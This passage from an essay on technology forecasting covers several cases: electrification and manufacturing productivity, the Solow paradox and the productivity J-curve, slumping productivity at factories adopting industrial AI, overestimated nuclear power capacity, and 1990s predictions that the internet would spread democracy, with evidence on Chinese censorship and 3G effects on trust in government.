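Economists often measure productivity as output relative to a weighted combination of labour and capital. This measure, total factor productivity, rises when firms get more from the same workers and machines. David and Wright found that in American manufacturing it grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades, then by more than 5% a year from 1919 to 1929. Growth accelerated in 13 of 14 major industry groups. The exception was transport equipment, where growth had already been very fast in the previous decade. Such a broad acceleration suggests a common cause, such as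 a general-purpose technology.

Other changes besides electrification may also have contributed to the productivity gains of the 1920s. More than a million European immigrants a year had arrived in the decade before 1914, but the war and then new laws ended mass immigration. By the 1920s, industrial wages were 50 to 70% higher, relative to prices, than ten years earlier. Employers became choosier about whom they hired and tried harder to keep their workers. Ford's assembly line was also spreading, along with better equipment for moving materials.

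Higher wages alone don't explain the figures well. If employers had simply replaced expensive workers with machines, output per hour would have risen and output per unit of capital would have fallen. Both rose, and industries with larger gains in one tended to have larger gains in the other. David and Wright also found that output per unit of capital rose more in industries that electrified more. But the assembly line could also have raised both measures. David and Wright count it as a "tributary" of electrification, partly because wires suited the new layouts better than shafts did. A historian who counted it separately would give electricity less credit. David had earlier calculated that the growth in motor capacity could account statistically for about half of the acceleration, leaving room for other causes.

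The delay and the gains varied by country. Britain built most of its national grid between 1929 and 1933, well after large regional networks had spread in the United States, but by the end of the 1930s its factories were about as electrified as American ones. Japan relied on steam for a shorter period, and from the mid-1920s the electric share of its factory power kept pace with the American share. Countries that electrified later could copy designs that the Americans had taken decades to work out, so a forty-year wait is not inherent to electricity, let alone to technology in general.

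Britain's gain was also much smaller than America's. Total factor productivity in British manufacturing grew by 1.9% a year from 1924 to 1937, up from 0.6% before the war. David and Wright suggest that American industry benefited from experienced managers and a growing supply of high-school graduates who could learn new routines, while Britain's apprenticeships declined without an adequate replacement. But Britain also had an overvalued currency and was losing export markets in the 1920s, so schooling and management don't explain the whole gap.

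### Computers and Solow's remark

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." This contrast became known as the productivity paradox, or the Solow paradox. David (2000), in *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth*, reports that the paradox got worse over the next decade. American output per hour grew by about 3.1% a year from 1950 to 1972, 1.3% from 1972 to 1988, and only 0.8% from 1988 to 1996.

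Economists had three main explanations. Some thought the statistics missed improvements such as round-the-clock telephone booking. Others thought enthusiasts had oversold computers. Daniel Sichel, for example, calculated that hardware and software were still too small a part of the economy to add more than about a quarter of a percentage point to annual growth. David favoured the third, that the gains were real but would take decades of reorganisation. He accepted Sichel's arithmetic, but it didn't explain why total factor productivity growth had collapsed.

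The parallel with electricity is fairly close in places. David and Wright describe how offices added personal computers to their existing mainframe computers, much as factories had added motors to their existing shafts, and often used them merely as screens for the mainframes. Personal computers made reports look better and easier to produce, but most organisations kept the same routines. David and Wright thought the history of electricity showed that it was too early to be disappointed in computers, but they denied that it showed a surge in productivity must come, or when.

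American output per hour grew by 2.8% a year from 1995 to 2004, about twice the rate of the previous two decades, according to Chad Syverson's *Challenges to Mismeasurement Explanations for the US Productivity Slowdown* (2017). Sichel changed his assessment as the figures changed. In *The Resurgence of Growth in the Late 1990s* (2000), he and Stephen Oliner attributed about two-thirds of the acceleration in productivity in the second half of the 1990s to making and using information technology.

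The US productivity surge of the late 1990s answered Solow's remark literally, since computers were now visible in the statistics, but it was weaker evidence of a general reorganisation. The McKinsey Global Institute's *US Productivity Growth, 1995–2000* (2001) traced nearly all the net acceleration to six sectors, including retail, wholesale and computer chip manufacturing. It attributed much of the acceleration to competition and better management, alongside technology. Other economists found wider gains among industries that used computers heavily. The surge also ended quickly. From 2005 to 2015, output per hour grew by only 1.3% a year, even though firms had far better computers and nearly all had the internet.

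### The productivity J-curve

David argues that the delay was real because factories had to change before they could produce more. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, also point to measurement error. Statisticians record a firm's purchase of a machine as an investment, but when its staff spend a year redesigning their work, statisticians usually record the wages and miss the new procedures and skills those wages paid for. Economists call such assets intangible capital.

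In its simplest form, with labour as the only input that statisticians count, the argument compares two ratios:

measured productivity = Y / L

corrected productivity = (Y + I) / (L + S)

Y is the output statisticians count, and L is labour. I is the value of the intangible capital the firm builds that year, and S is the value of the services it gets from intangible capital built earlier. At first I is large and S is small, so measured productivity is too low. Later the firm builds less and uses more, so measured productivity is too high. The full model works with growth rates and includes ordinary capital, but the error arises in the same way.

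Suppose a firm has 100 workers, each of whom produces one unit of output a year. For two years, ten of them redesign the work instead. The redesign is worth the 20 units they would have produced, but it is of no use until it is finished. From year 3, everyone is back in production, and the redesign adds 4 units a year.

| Year | Workers on redesign | Y | Measured productivity | I | S | Corrected productivity |
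|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 10 | 90 | 0.90 | 10 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 10 | 90 | 0.90 | 10 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0 | 104 | 1.04 | 0 | 4 | 1.00 |

Measured productivity falls by 10% and later rises to 4% above its starting point, roughly forming a J on a graph. Corrected productivity stays the same throughout, because the firm has paid for an asset and then earned a return on it. Someone who saw only the official figures would think the firm got worse at its work for two years and then suddenly improved.

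The correction is right only if the redesign is worth 20 units. If the redesign fails, the ten workers have produced nothing, and 0.90 was the right figure. Nobody can tell the two cases apart in year 1 from output and hours alone.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated the missing capital from share prices. When investors valued a company's software at more than it cost, the researchers attributed the excess to the training and redesign that went with the software. After adjusting for the intangible capital that accompanies computer hardware and software, they estimated that American total factor productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9% higher than the official figures showed. Share prices can also be high because a company has little competition or investors are too optimistic, so the estimate could be much too large.

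Even taken at face value, the correction doesn't explain the slowdown after 2004. In an earlier draft, the gap was 11.3% at the end of 2004. A rise from 11.3% to 15.9% over 13 years adds about 0.3 percentage points a year to growth, but growth in output per hour had slowed by about 1.5 points. The gap had also been widening before 2004, so the correction raises growth in both periods and explains even less of the difference between them.

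### A dip inside factories that use AI

National figures mix firms at different stages, so evidence from individual factories is a better test of the first half of the productivity J-curve. Kristina McElheran and colleagues provided some in *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (2025), using US Census Bureau data on manufacturers for 2017 and 2021. The technologies were mostly older industrial forms of AI, such as systems that inspect products by camera, and the data predate ChatGPT.

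Productivity and profits fell in the short run at factories that adopted AI. These factories also held more half-finished goods, bought more robots and cut jobs, which suggests they were changing their production methods. A simple comparison showed a productivity loss of 1.33 percentage points. After correcting for factories choosing whether to adopt AI, the researchers estimated a loss as high as 60 points. A typical factory could hardly lose that much and stay open, so the finding that productivity fell is more believable than the size of that estimate.

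Older businesses suffered most of the losses. Among older factories, about a third of the loss came from giving up structured management practices, such as tracking production targets. That is hard to describe as investment, since the factories seem to have weakened useful practices while installing new technology. The dip in a J-curve can therefore contain real waste as well as assets that statisticians miss.

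The evidence for the later rise is weaker. Among factories that survived, those that had adopted AI before 2017 grew faster afterwards. This comparison leaves out early adopters that closed, which makes early adoption look better than it was.

### What would count against the theory

David described a "technological presbyopia", or long-sightedness, in which enthusiasts see the distant future clearly but miss the obstacles just ahead. People can use this kind of argument, like Amara's law, to excuse almost any disappointment. The economists Alan Blinder and Richard Quandt complained in 1997 that "the long run" was too vague to be useful, and that the growing pains of computing might change but never go away.

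Researchers can test the J-curve. For unmeasured investment to hide one percentage point of growth every year, it must rise by about 1% of output every year, reaching an extra 10% of output after a decade. Spending on that scale should show up in payrolls, training records and consultants' fees. If researchers found little there, they should conclude that the technology had done less than its supporters hoped.

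The later overshoot is also a test. In the example, measured productivity passes its old level as soon as the ten workers return to production. If firms stop adding to their redesign work and measured productivity still doesn't rise within a few years, much of that work was probably wasted. Supporters could always answer that firms are still investing, but they would have to show that the spending continues.

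Comparing firms could settle the matter sooner. Firms that buy a technology and redesign their work should eventually do better than similar firms that buy it and change nothing. The electrical engineers of the 1920s never made that comparison, and nobody can make it now because the census counted motors but didn't record where the machines stood.

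## Nuclear power, a working technology that many countries stopped building

Factory owners took decades to adopt electric motors, but nearly all of them eventually did. Nuclear power, by contrast, spread quickly for about twenty years, and then many countries stopped ordering reactors, although their existing ones produced electricity.

### "Too cheap to meter"

In September 1954, Lewis Strauss, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), told a meeting of science writers that their children would enjoy electricity "too cheap to meter". In the same passage, he predicted that people would know of famine only as history, travel at great speed under the sea, and live much longer.

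Supporters of nuclear power have often said that Strauss meant fusion, which joins light atoms, rather than fission, which splits heavy ones and powers every commercial reactor. Fusion research was still secret in 1954, so he couldn't have named it. Thomas Wellock, the historian of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, found nothing in Strauss's papers to support this defence, as he explains in the NRC's *Too Cheap to Meter*. The suggestions Strauss's staff made for the speech were about fission. A few days after the speech, reporters asked Strauss about commercial power from "atomic piles", meaning fission reactors, and he repeated the prediction and said the day might be close at hand. When he revealed the fusion programme in 1955, he called fusion power a very long-range prospect.

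So Strauss almost certainly meant fission, but he had told the writers he was speaking for himself, not for the AEC. The electricity industry disliked the phrase from the start. The president of one Ohio utility called it a myth, because fuel made up only a small part of a customer's bill. Even if fuel were free, someone would still have to pay for the power station, the wires and the staff. Building the plant typically accounts for 60 to 70% of the cost of nuclear electricity, according to *Commercial Nuclear Electric Power in the United States*, a 1994 review by the government economists Gielecki and Hewlett.

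### What officials expected by 2000

Official forecasts were more modest than Strauss's, but they were also far too high. They are easier to check because they were given in gigawatts (GW) of capacity. One large reactor provides about 1 GW. World capacity grew from 7 GW in 1965 to 20 GW in 1970 and about 92 GW in 1975. American utilities ordered an average of 23 reactors a year between 1965 and 1973.

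| Forecast for 2000 | Area | Capacity expected |
|---|---|---|
| AEC, 1972 | United States | 825–1,500 GW |
| AEC, 1974 | United States | 850–1,400 GW |
| AEC, 1974 | World | 2,450–3,950 GW |
| International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), 1974 | World | 3,600 GW most likely, 5,300 GW at most |

American capacity was 99 GW in 1994 and about the same in 2000. World capacity was 377 GW at the end of 2025, according to IAEA figures in the World Nuclear Association's *IEA Scenarios and the Outlook for Nuclear Power*. That is about a tenth of what the IAEA had thought most likely for 2000.

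Forecasters did not become more accurate as they gained experience. Goodman and Krymm's *Nuclear Power Growth and Fuel Requirements, 1975-2000* lists successive forecasts of American nuclear capacity in 1980, which rose from 40 GW (made in 1962) to 95 GW (1966) and 151 GW (1971), then fell to 102 GW (1974). Actual capacity was a little over 50 GW, so the 1962 forecast was the closest. Later forecasters had seen a rush of orders and treated it as a trend.

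Goodman and Krymm's 1975 article for the IAEA shows why the high forecasts for nuclear power seemed reasonable. The price of oil had just quadrupled. They put the fuel cost of a kilowatt-hour at 1.6 cents for oil and no more than 0.4 cents for nuclear power, a saving that would repay the extra cost of building a reactor within three or four years. By their figures, on cost alone, nearly every large new power station from 1980 should have been nuclear, until reactors produced more than 80% of electricity.

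The forecasters knew that cost was not the only consideration. They identified most of the right obstacles, naming high interest rates, licensing, safety and public attitudes, but greatly underestimated their size. For its maximum of 5,300 GW, the IAEA assumed that all the constraints specific to nuclear power would disappear within ten years, and its most likely figure was only about a third lower.

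### Why the orders stopped

Growth in electricity demand slowed first. Gielecki and Hewlett report that American demand grew by 8.3% a year from 1950 to 1973 and by 2.9% a year from 1974 to 1993. Between 1974 and 2000, demand would have risen about eightfold at the old rate but only roughly doubled at the new one. Utilities that had ordered plants expecting the old rate had too many of every kind.

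Slower growth in demand explains much of the shortfall, but not all of it. A forecaster in 1974 who scaled down the AEC's range to allow for it would still have predicted about 225 to 370 GW, more than twice what the country built.

Reactors had also become much more expensive. Gielecki and Hewlett give costs for 75 American plants in 1982 dollars per kilowatt of capacity, excluding interest.

| Construction began | Estimate at the start | Final cost |
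|---|---|---|
| 1966–67 | 298 | 623 |
| 1970–71 | 404 | 1,407 |
| 1974–75 | 615 | 2,346 |
| 1976–77 | 794 | 2,132 |

The last group cost 3.4 times as much as the first. Utilities kept raising their estimates, but the estimates stayed too low. Final costs were about 14% higher than even the estimates made when plants were 90% complete. Manufacturers had moved to large reactors before they had much experience with small ones. Large reactors were cheaper per kilowatt in principle, but they took so much longer to build that the extra expense outweighed the saving. Most were also custom-built, so a crew's experience at one site was less useful at the next.

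Interest made delays more expensive. Suppose a utility spends $1 billion on a reactor in equal amounts at the end of each year. If construction takes five years and the interest rate is 5%, the utility owes about $1.1 billion on completion. Doubling the construction time raises that to $1.26 billion, and raising the interest rate to 12% instead brings it to $1.27 billion. With both changes, the utility owes $1.75 billion. American utilities faced both long delays and high interest rates in the late 1970s and early 1980s, so the table understates what they paid.

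American utilities placed their last reactor order of the period in 1978, and they never completed any reactor ordered after 1973. The decline had therefore begun before the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, its best-known cause, in March 1979. The accident made existing projects slower and more expensive, because regulators demanded new equipment and procedures, and it gave opponents a strong argument.

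Organised opposition was most effective locally. Californians voted in 1989 to close the Rancho Seco plant, which had performed badly. Nevada's legislature tried to ban storing highly radioactive waste after Congress chose Yucca Mountain as the only candidate for a national repository. By 1994 the government had moved the repository's opening date from 1998 to 2010, and used fuel was piling up at the power stations.

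In 1979 GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, estimated that if regulators issued no new construction permits, US nuclear capacity would still reach 152 GW as utilities finished the plants that already had permits. Actual capacity was about a third lower, because utilities abandoned many plants they had permission to build. A refusal of permits can't explain those cancellations, although the cost of complying with new rules may have contributed.

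### Whether regulation or faulty engineering raised the cost

People who blame regulation can point to the growth in staffing. The average American plant had 150 employees in 1977 and more than 1,000 in 1990, according to a private study that Gielecki and Hewlett cite. In 1978, a typical plant with one reactor had one oversight employee for every 23 production workers, and by 1990 it had almost one for each. The added staff weakened nuclear power's main advantage, its low running costs. By 1992, a nuclear plant cost about as much to run as one burning fossil fuel.

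There is also good evidence that the plants had real defects. Corrosion and cracking in plants from the 1970s were worse than engineers had expected, for reasons unrelated to Three Mile Island. Utilities had to replace the steam generators at 11 reactors whose average age was about 11 years, at an average cost of $108 million, although the generators were supposed to last 40 years or more. Costs had also exceeded expectations before the rules became so strict. The manufacturers that sold the first commercial plants at fixed prices in the 1960s lost money on them.

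Gielecki and Hewlett attribute the stricter rules both to public pressure and to the need to solve engineering problems in a technology that was still maturing. They don't estimate how much each contributed, and the two are hard to separate. If a valve fails at one plant and the regulator orders every other plant to replace the same valve, an accountant could reasonably count the expense as either regulation or repair. The real disagreement is about whether each rule prevented enough harm to justify its cost, and total construction costs don't measure that.

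### The same reactors in other countries

In 1974, after oil prices rose, Pierre Messmer's government in France decided that nearly all new power stations would be nuclear. The state-owned utility, EDF, ordered reactors in large batches from one manufacturer, using a design licensed from the American company Westinghouse. Costs rose in France too, but far less steeply than in the United States. According to Infodujour's *Nucléaire : la France rattrapée par le climat, l'Ukraine par la guerre*, nuclear power supplied 68.1% of French electricity in 2025, the highest share in the world. The American share is about a fifth.

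South Korea followed a similar path a few years later. Its state-controlled utility bought American reactors, adapted the technology into a standard Korean design and built it repeatedly. Nuclear power now supplies roughly a third of the country's electricity.

Both countries had a central buyer that could commit to a long series of reactors, while dozens of American utilities each made their own decisions. French opponents held large protests but had fewer ways to block a project than Americans did. The most effective was to win an election. François Mitterrand cancelled a planned plant at Plogoff in Brittany after he became president in 1981.

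The comparison shows that the technology did not limit nuclear power to a fifth of a country's electricity. It doesn't isolate the effect of institutions, because France and South Korea also had little oil or gas of their own, while the United States had plenty of cheap coal.

France has since found it hard to repeat its success. It didn't start building any reactors between 1991 and 2007, and it connected the next one, Flamanville-3, to the grid 18 years after work began. The estimated cost of its next six reactors has risen by 41% since 2021, and the first is not due until 2038. A country that stops building reactors loses experienced workers and suppliers, so it can't simply resume at the old price.

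### Refusal is different from delay

Austria finished a reactor at Zwentendorf, on the Danube, in the 1970s. In November 1978, Austrians voted against starting it, by 50.5% to 49.5%, and it has never run. They rejected a finished reactor, whereas the factory owners who kept their steam engines in 1900 were mostly postponing a purchase.

American utilities mostly made a third kind of decision, that reactors cost too much. Lower prices could reverse that decision, but prices might never fall. A forecaster who mistakes either outcome for a delay will keep pushing back the predicted date when she should be lowering her estimate of how much the technology will be used.

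A forecaster can't tell from the early part of an S-curve whether she is setting the ceiling too high or too low. Two logistic curves can both pass through the world's nuclear capacity in 1970 and 1975, even if one levels off at 400 GW and the other at 4,000 GW. For 1965 they give 3.7 and 4.3 GW, so the earlier record hardly helps to choose between them. For 2000 they give about 400 and 3,900 GW. The IAEA's forecast was close to the higher figure, but actual capacity was close to the lower one.

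Even the lower curve cannot show a decline, because a logistic curve never falls. Germany closed its last three reactors in 2023. Nuclear power's share of world electricity fell from a peak of 17.5% in 1996 to 8.8% in 2025, according to Yeniçağ's *Güneş ve rüzgâr enerjisi küresel elektrik üretiminde nükleeri geride bıraktı*. The article is a Turkish newspaper's account of the World Nuclear Industry Status Report, an annual survey that is sceptical of the industry. The share fell mostly because other sources grew. Nuclear output was 2,677 terawatt-hours in 2024, only 14 more than in 2006, according to pv magazine's *2024 record nuclear power output irrelevant to global energy landscape* (2025).

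A country's rejection of nuclear power isn't always permanent either. Taiwan completed its withdrawal in 2025 and has already begun what may be a reversal, according to nuclear-news' *World Nuclear Industry Status Report 2026 is out* (2026).

### The revival of the 2020s

In 2023, more than 20 countries pledged to triple the world's nuclear capacity by 2050. Reactors generated a record 2,702 terawatt-hours in 2025, and 82 GW of capacity is under construction, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Executive Summary* (2026). The association, which represents the industry, calculates that capacity would reach 1,457 GW in 2050 if governments met all their targets and existing reactors kept running. It also says tripling would eventually require countries to build about six times as fast as they do now.

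Of the eleven reactors on which construction began in 2025, by the association's count, nine were in China and two in Russia. Over the past 20 years, China added 52.3 GW of nuclear capacity while the rest of the world lost 30.7 GW, according to Yeniçağ. The economist John Quiggin argues in *The state of nuclear power in 2026* (2026) that the pledge has so far produced only one final decision to invest, for two reactors at Sizewell in England. His verdict on the revival is harsh, but a government spends far less by signing a pledge than by ordering a reactor.

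Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, expects growth to come from electrification and AI data centres, according to KSL's *Nuclear power could more than triple by 2060, UN agency says*. Industry, electric cars and air conditioning are also increasing demand for electricity.

The IAEA's latest projections for nuclear capacity in 2050 range from 641 to 1,045 GW. Even the high projection is less than half the lowest figure the AEC gave in 1974 for the year 2000. Part of the longer-term growth depends on small modular reactors, which manufacturers hope to build largely in factories. In the IAEA's high case, these could provide up to 284 GW by 2060, or nearly 950 reactors of 300 megawatts each (Hunt, 2026, *IAEA's projections suggest there could be 1,000 SMRs by 2060*).

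## The internet and the forecast that it would spread democracy

Many countries stopped building reactors, but hardly any refused the internet. American optimists of the 1990s forecast that the internet would spread quickly and make the world freer. It did spread quickly, but its effect on freedom has been mixed at best. Slow adoption, which explains much of the delay with electric motors, can't explain this failure.

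### What the optimists forecast

John Perry Barlow wrote *A Declaration of the Independence of Cyberspace* (1996) in response to an American law, signed the same day, that restricted indecent language online. Barlow, who had co-founded the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which campaigns for civil liberties online, told governments that they had no sovereignty on the internet. He argued that states keep order by physical force, but people have no bodies online and their identities may be spread over many jurisdictions. He named seven countries, including China, Russia and the United States, that were putting up "guard posts" against liberty. He wrote that these might work "for a small time", but not once digital media covered the world.

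Barlow admitted in his covering email that he was being grandiose, and most of the text is a manifesto, but the claim about guard posts is a testable forecast. His side won its immediate fight in 1997, when the US Supreme Court struck down the main limits on indecent speech online. But it won because a national court applied a national constitution, so the victory did not show that the internet was independent of governments.

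In July 1997, *Wired* magazine published "The Long Boom", in which the futurists Peter Schwartz and Peter Leyden predicted 25 years of prosperity, freedom and environmental improvement. They expected new technology and open markets to reinforce each other. *The end of the Long Boom* (Dunn, 2022) found that some of their technical predictions were good and a few were too cautious. For example, they expected Intel to build a billion-transistor chip around 2010, but Dunn dates it to 2005. Schwartz and Leyden also predicted that economic growth would make China democratic and that Russia would stop frightening the West.

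The article listed ten "scenario spoilers" that could cut the boom short, including a new cold war between the United States and China, a Russian kleptocracy, soaring energy prices and an uncontrollable plague. After the list spread on Twitter, Snopes' *Did Wired Mag Publish 'Scary Accurate' Predictions About 21st Century in 1997?* (2021) confirmed that it was genuine. The list did not include the possibility that governments might use the new networks to control people.

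Leyden later wrote that all ten had happened in some form and that the main story had still come true. He noted that the internet had grown from 25 million users to 4 billion, and China's economy from under $1 trillion to $15 trillion. Karpf, in *The Curse of the Long Boom*, objects that people who adjust their old predictions until they look right never learn anything from them. Leyden's evidence of growth is strong, but it doesn't address the prediction that growth would make China democratic.

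Clinton (2000) made the best-known version of the forecast about China in *Remarks at the Paul H. Nitze School of Advanced International Studies*. He was asking Congress to grant China permanent normal trading status as it prepared to join the World Trade Organization. "In the new century, liberty will spread by cell phone and cable modem," he said. He compared China's crackdown on the internet to trying to "nail Jell-O to the wall."

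The internet was only part of Clinton's argument. He also said that the Communist Party had controlled people partly by being their employer and landlord, and that it would lose this power as state firms shrank. People who had gained economic freedom would then demand a greater say in politics. He acknowledged that trade would not create a free society overnight or guarantee political reform. But he had a vote to win, and he also made the much stronger claim that economic innovation and political empowerment would "inevitably go hand in hand".

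To support his case, Clinton quoted a letter from Martin Lee, leader of Hong Kong's Democratic Party, who thought the trade agreement offered the best long-term chance of China becoming a respected member of the world community. In 2021 a Hong Kong court convicted Lee of taking part in an unauthorised protest.

### How quickly people went online

As Comin and Mestieri's figures showed, the internet reached countries far sooner after its invention than the telephone or the car did. ABC Color's *La tasa de personas conectadas a internet en el mundo supera por* (2026) covers the internet's later spread, using records from the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for digital technologies. The figures for 2025 and 2026 come directly from the ITU (2026).

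| Year | Share of the world's population using the internet |
|---|---|
| 2005 | 15% |
| 2009 | passed 25% |
| 2019 | passed 50% |
| 2025 | 74% |
| 2026 | 76% |

Internet use grew faster in China than in the world as a whole. In May 2000, Clinton said that China had gone from 2 million users to 9 million and then 20 million in three years. Official Chinese counts reached 457 million at the end of 2010, about a third of the population, and 1.1 billion at the end of 2024, nearly four-fifths. Clinton correctly foresaw very rapid growth, and China now has more internet users than any other country.

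Slow adoption is still a fair explanation for why the forecast has not come true in the poorest countries, where a forecaster could reasonably ask for more time, but not in China. According to IT-Online's *Despite 6,3bn people online, digital divides persist* (2026), 93% of people in high-income countries use the internet but only 32% in low-income ones. Network coverage is no longer the main obstacle, because 97% of the world's population lives within reach of a 3G mobile network or better. But only 57% of people aged 10 and over in low-income countries own a mobile phone. People in rich countries also use more mobile data, about 20 gigabytes a month per subscription compared with 3.4 in poor ones.

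### How China's government used the internet

Barlow conceded that people online would continue to consent to governments' rule over their bodies, and he seems to have underestimated how much this mattered. Users have homes where police can find them, and internet companies have offices, staff and licences. Governments can use these to control internet use without controlling every cable.

China left much of its censorship to internet companies. *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression* (King, Pan and Roberts, 2013) reports that each site employed up to 1,000 censors and that the authorities could fine or close a site that failed to comply. It cites estimates of another 20,000 to 50,000 internet police and monitors, and 250,000 to 300,000 "50 cent party members", whom officials recruited to take part in online discussions. Some blocks kept out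 whole foreign websites, and others stopped people from posting banned words. Users got round the word filters with puns, so censors also read and deleted posts by hand after they appeared.

King and colleagues studied those deletions by collecting posts from 1,382 Chinese websites in the first half of 2011, usually before the censors reached them, and repeatedly checking which had disappeared. They chose 85 topics, from the dissident artist Ai Weiwei to a popular video game, and analysed a random sample of 127,283 of the 3.7 million posts they had gathered. Censors removed about 13% of posts overall, mostly within a day.

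Political sensitivity was a poor guide to what the censors deleted. They removed 24% of posts on topics that King and colleagues had marked as highly sensitive, and 16% on those marked as harmless. The researchers therefore identified the events behind 87 sudden bursts of discussion and compared the deletion rate during each burst with the topic's usual rate. On average, the rate rose by 27 percentage points for events that might bring people together to act, such as a protest, but fell by 1 point for government policies and 4 points for other news.

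They then compared posts that criticised the state with posts that supported it.

| Posts about | Share deleted, critical or supportive |
|---|---|
| Ai Weiwei's arrest, protests in Inner Mongolia, bombings in Fuzhou | About 80% |
| The one-child policy, corruption policy, rising food prices | About 10% |

Censors left up one post that called a city government shameless and said its officials all had mistresses. They deleted another that praised the government's policy on housing demolition, because it was about the Fuzhou bombings. After the Fukushima nuclear accident in Japan set off a rush to buy salt, they also removed false rumours, unrelated to the government, that iodine in salt protected people from radiation. King and colleagues concluded that the censors were trying to stop anyone except the state from mobilising crowds. As exceptions to this pattern, the censors deleted pornography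 and criticism of themselves at a high rate all the time.

This policy can make a government stronger. Complaints show officials what people are angry about and which local leaders are corrupt, and deletions keep the complainers from organising. Clinton had quoted a party official in Shenyang who said that "to improve social control, we have got to let the masses have a say". Clinton expected events to prove the official wrong, but the evidence from 2011 supports the official's view over Clinton's.

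The results probably make Chinese users look freer than they were. King and colleagues could not count what people were too frightened to write, and they didn't study arrests or threats. They also left out the short posts on Weibo, China's equivalent of Twitter. *Dilemma of Criticism*, a later study of Chinese censorship, contrasts their explanation with the view that the party tends to ban news that directly threatens its legitimacy, and treats both as open hypotheses. King, Pan and Roberts have since tested their account by writing their own posts and submitting them at random to many Chinese sites, and they found the same pattern. But both studies describe a particular period. In September 2013, China's highest court ruled that people could go to prison for a false and defamatory post that 5,000 users had viewed or 500 had shared, which gave critics a new reason to keep quiet.

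### The argument over the Arab uprisings

In early 2011, protesters forced out the rulers of Tunisia and Egypt within a month of each other, and many observers credited Facebook and Twitter. Wael Ghonim, a Google employee who ran a Facebook page that helped start the Egyptian protests, told CNN that giving a society the internet was enough to liberate it. Political scientists already called this idea "liberation technology".

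The forecast had a sensible basis, because the internet can show people how many others plan to protest. Many people will join a protest only if they expect a crowd, because a crowd is safer. Someone who sees that 50,000 others have promised to come has a reason to go that she didn't have when she was complaining to her neighbours. Censors who control television and newspapers can't easily stop friends from passing this information to each other online.

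The writer Evgeny Morozov had published the main objections in *The Net Delusion* just before Egypt's president fell. He argued that the internet would distract more people with entertainment than it would draw into politics, and that it also made propaganda and surveillance cheaper. An online list of 50,000 people who plan to attend a protest, for example, is even more useful to the police than to the other protesters. After the Iranian protests of 2009, the authorities put photographs of demonstrators online and asked the public to identify them.

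Morozov also thought that journalists gave online tools credit that belonged to organisers. The pattern across countries partly supports him. In 2010 about two-thirds of people in the United Arab Emirates used the internet, compared with about one in seven in Libya and one in eight in Yemen, but the uprisings were in Libya and Yemen. Bahrain had both high use and a large uprising. Widespread internet use was evidently neither necessary for a revolt nor enough to cause one.

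Evidence from Cairo gives the optimists more support. Soon after the protests, Zeynep Tufekci and Christopher Wilson surveyed about a thousand people who had taken part. Around half had first heard of the protests face to face and over a quarter through Facebook. Those who used social media were much more likely to have come on the first day, when going was most dangerous. The survey included only protesters, so it can't show how many people would have stayed at home without Facebook. The crowds also kept growing during the five days when Egypt's government shut down almost the whole internet.

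Better evidence comes from comparing places that got a technology at different times. *3G Internet and Confidence in Government* (Guriev, Melnikov and Zhuravskaya, 2019) summarises several such studies. Manacorda and Tesei found that basic mobile phone networks made protests more common during economic downturns in Africa between 1998 and 2012. Enikolopov, Makarin and Petrova found that social media helped people coordinate protests in Russia. These results support the claim that cheap communication makes protest easier. But easier protest need not lead to democracy, since Russia's government survived the protests and has become far more repressive.

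The outcomes of the Arab uprisings are also evidence against the forecast. Egypt's army took power in 2013. Tunisia built a democracy, but its elected president suspended parliament in 2021 and has ruled largely without opposition since. Libya, Syria and Yemen had civil wars. Even if social media helped to remove the old rulers, it did not determine which group had the weapons, money or organisation to replace them. In 2015 the Egyptian activist Wael Ghonim said he had been wrong to claim that the internet was all a society needed to liberate itself.

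### Mobile internet and confidence in governments

Guriev and colleagues carried out the broadest test of what happens to political opinion when people get online. They matched interviews with 840,537 people in 116 countries between 2008 and 2017 to maps of 3G coverage in 2,232 regions. 3G was important to the growth of social media because it was the first mobile technology that let people browse freely and share videos from a phone.

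A simple comparison of regions with and without 3G would be misleading, because operators build first in rich cities. Guriev and colleagues compared changes instead. In simplified form, their model is:

confidence = γ × coverage + region effect + year effect + other factors

Coverage is the share of a region's people within reach of 3G. The region effect accounts for lasting differences between regions, and the year effect accounts for changes that happened in all of them. γ measures how confidence changed in regions where coverage grew faster than elsewhere.

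In an average region, 39% of the population gained access over the decade. This lowered confidence in the national government by an estimated 2.5 percentage points, from an average of 51%, and raised the share of people who believed government corruption was widespread by 1.4 points, from 77%. Going from no coverage to full coverage would lower confidence by about 6.4 points (2.5 divided by 0.39), a noticeable but far from revolutionary change.

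Confidence in the government might have fallen because something else was changing in the places where operators built networks. But Guriev and colleagues found that confidence did not fall before 3G arrived. They also found no effect on confidence in the local police, whom people can judge without going online. They got similar results from a test based on lightning, which damages equipment and slows the building of networks but would not obviously affect opinions about the government.

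The effect of 3G on confidence in government varied between countries. Where governments censored the internet, 3G increased internet use but did not reduce confidence. Where the internet was free but the government controlled the press, confidence fell by more than the average. In the least corrupt countries, such as Denmark and Switzerland, confidence rose. Guriev and colleagues attribute these differences to what people learn. News of a scandal lowers voters' opinion of their government, but Danes who compare their government with others may come to think better of it.

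The finding about censorship needs some caution because people in a dictatorship may not tell an interviewer what they really think, which could hide a loss of confidence. The researchers also had direct internet censorship scores for only 46 countries, and assumed that democracies without scores did not censor heavily. This is reasonable, but the group of censored countries is small.

Guriev and colleagues then looked at 102 parliamentary elections in 33 European democracies, over a period when 3G coverage in an average district rose from 37% to 90% of the population. They estimate that this increase reduced the governing party's vote share by 4.7 percentage points, while right-wing populists gained 4.6 points and left-wing populists 3.6. Other opposition parties, including the Greens, gained nothing, and turnout fell by 2 points. "The Long Boom" had listed a social and cultural backlash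 as a danger to progress, but Schwartz and Leyden did not foresee that the internet itself might help the parties behind such a backlash win votes.

Whether this was good for democracy depends partly on one's view of those parties. Democracy is meant to let voters remove a corrupt government, and Guriev and colleagues show that 3G made people more likely to notice real corruption. They describe a 2017 YouTube film that accused Dmitry Medvedev, then Russia's prime minister, of corruption, and false stories that spread through WhatsApp during Jair Bolsonaro's campaign for the Brazilian presidency a year later. They had no data to show which kind of message did more to reduce confidence in government overall.

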